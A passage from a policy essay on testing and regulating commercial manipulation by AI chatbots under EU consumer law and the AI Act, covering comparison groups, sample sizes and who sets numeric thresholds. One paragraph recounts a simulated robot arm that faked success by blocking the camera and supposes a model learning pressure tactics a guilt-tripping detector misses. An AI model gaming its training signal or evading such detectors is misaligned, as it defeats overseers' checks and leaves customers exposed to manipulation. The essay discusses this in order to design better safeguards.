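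A company could make the difference look small by making its supposedly neutral version slow and confusing, so that many customers stay with either version. The law could prevent this by defining the neutral version, for example as a cancellation that takes a few clicks and includes no request to reconsider. A company could also test too few people. With 300 customers in each group, the same shares of 20% and 29% give an interval of about 2.2 to 15.8 points, which no longer proves an effect above five points. The rules would need to set a minimum sample size or require the company to show that the effect is below the threshold.

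Unlike printed forms, AI models can be optimised for the test during training. Franklin and colleagues recall a simulated robot arm that was being trained to pick up a ball. It learned to block the camera's view with its hand, so that it only appeared to have succeeded. A model penalised whenever a detector detects guilt-tripping might learn forms of pressure that the detector misses. Publishing the definition but keeping the exact test conversations secret would make this harder, as would unannounced checks of the live product.

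### Who should set the threshold?

Official documents from 2025 and 2026 provide parts of such a test but no numerical threshold for ordinary commercial manipulation. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act describe kinds of evidence, and the Code of Practice lets each developer choose its tiers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines also suggest that companies follow state-of-the-art practices and industry standards to prevent significant unintended harm. Following a technical standard on manipulation could therefore help a company's case, but it would not protect the company automatically. The AI Act presumes compliance for those who follow harmonised standards only in its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, not in the Article 5 bans.

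Standards bodies are well suited to deciding how to run the experiment, including the sample size, the wording of the warning and how to handle people who drop out. They are less suited to choosing the threshold, such as whether a company may keep 4% or 8% of its departing customers through guilt. That choice depends on how much pressure consumers should have to put up with, and subscription companies would be among those with the most reason to join the committee.

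Courts could arrive at a number case by case, but this would take years, and national judges might choose different ones. The European Commission cites divergent national interpretations as a reason to replace the 2005 Directive with a regulation. But its review of consumer law concluded that broad principles had provided the certainty a diverse market needed. That is an argument against putting a single percentage in the general clause, which has to work for door-to-door sales as well as chatbots.

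The most defensible arrangement is for the legislature to define the elements, the neutral comparison and the factors that determine the threshold, and for a regulator to set the threshold for each type of transaction after a public consultation. In the EU, a delegated act setting the threshold could face the same objection as one extending the blacklist, that it changes an essential part of the law. The Parliament and the Council could reduce that risk by fixing a range, such as three to eight points, and letting the Commission choose within it. The first threshold would be a guess based on few experiments, so the law should require the regulator to publish its reasons and revise the threshold when better data are available.
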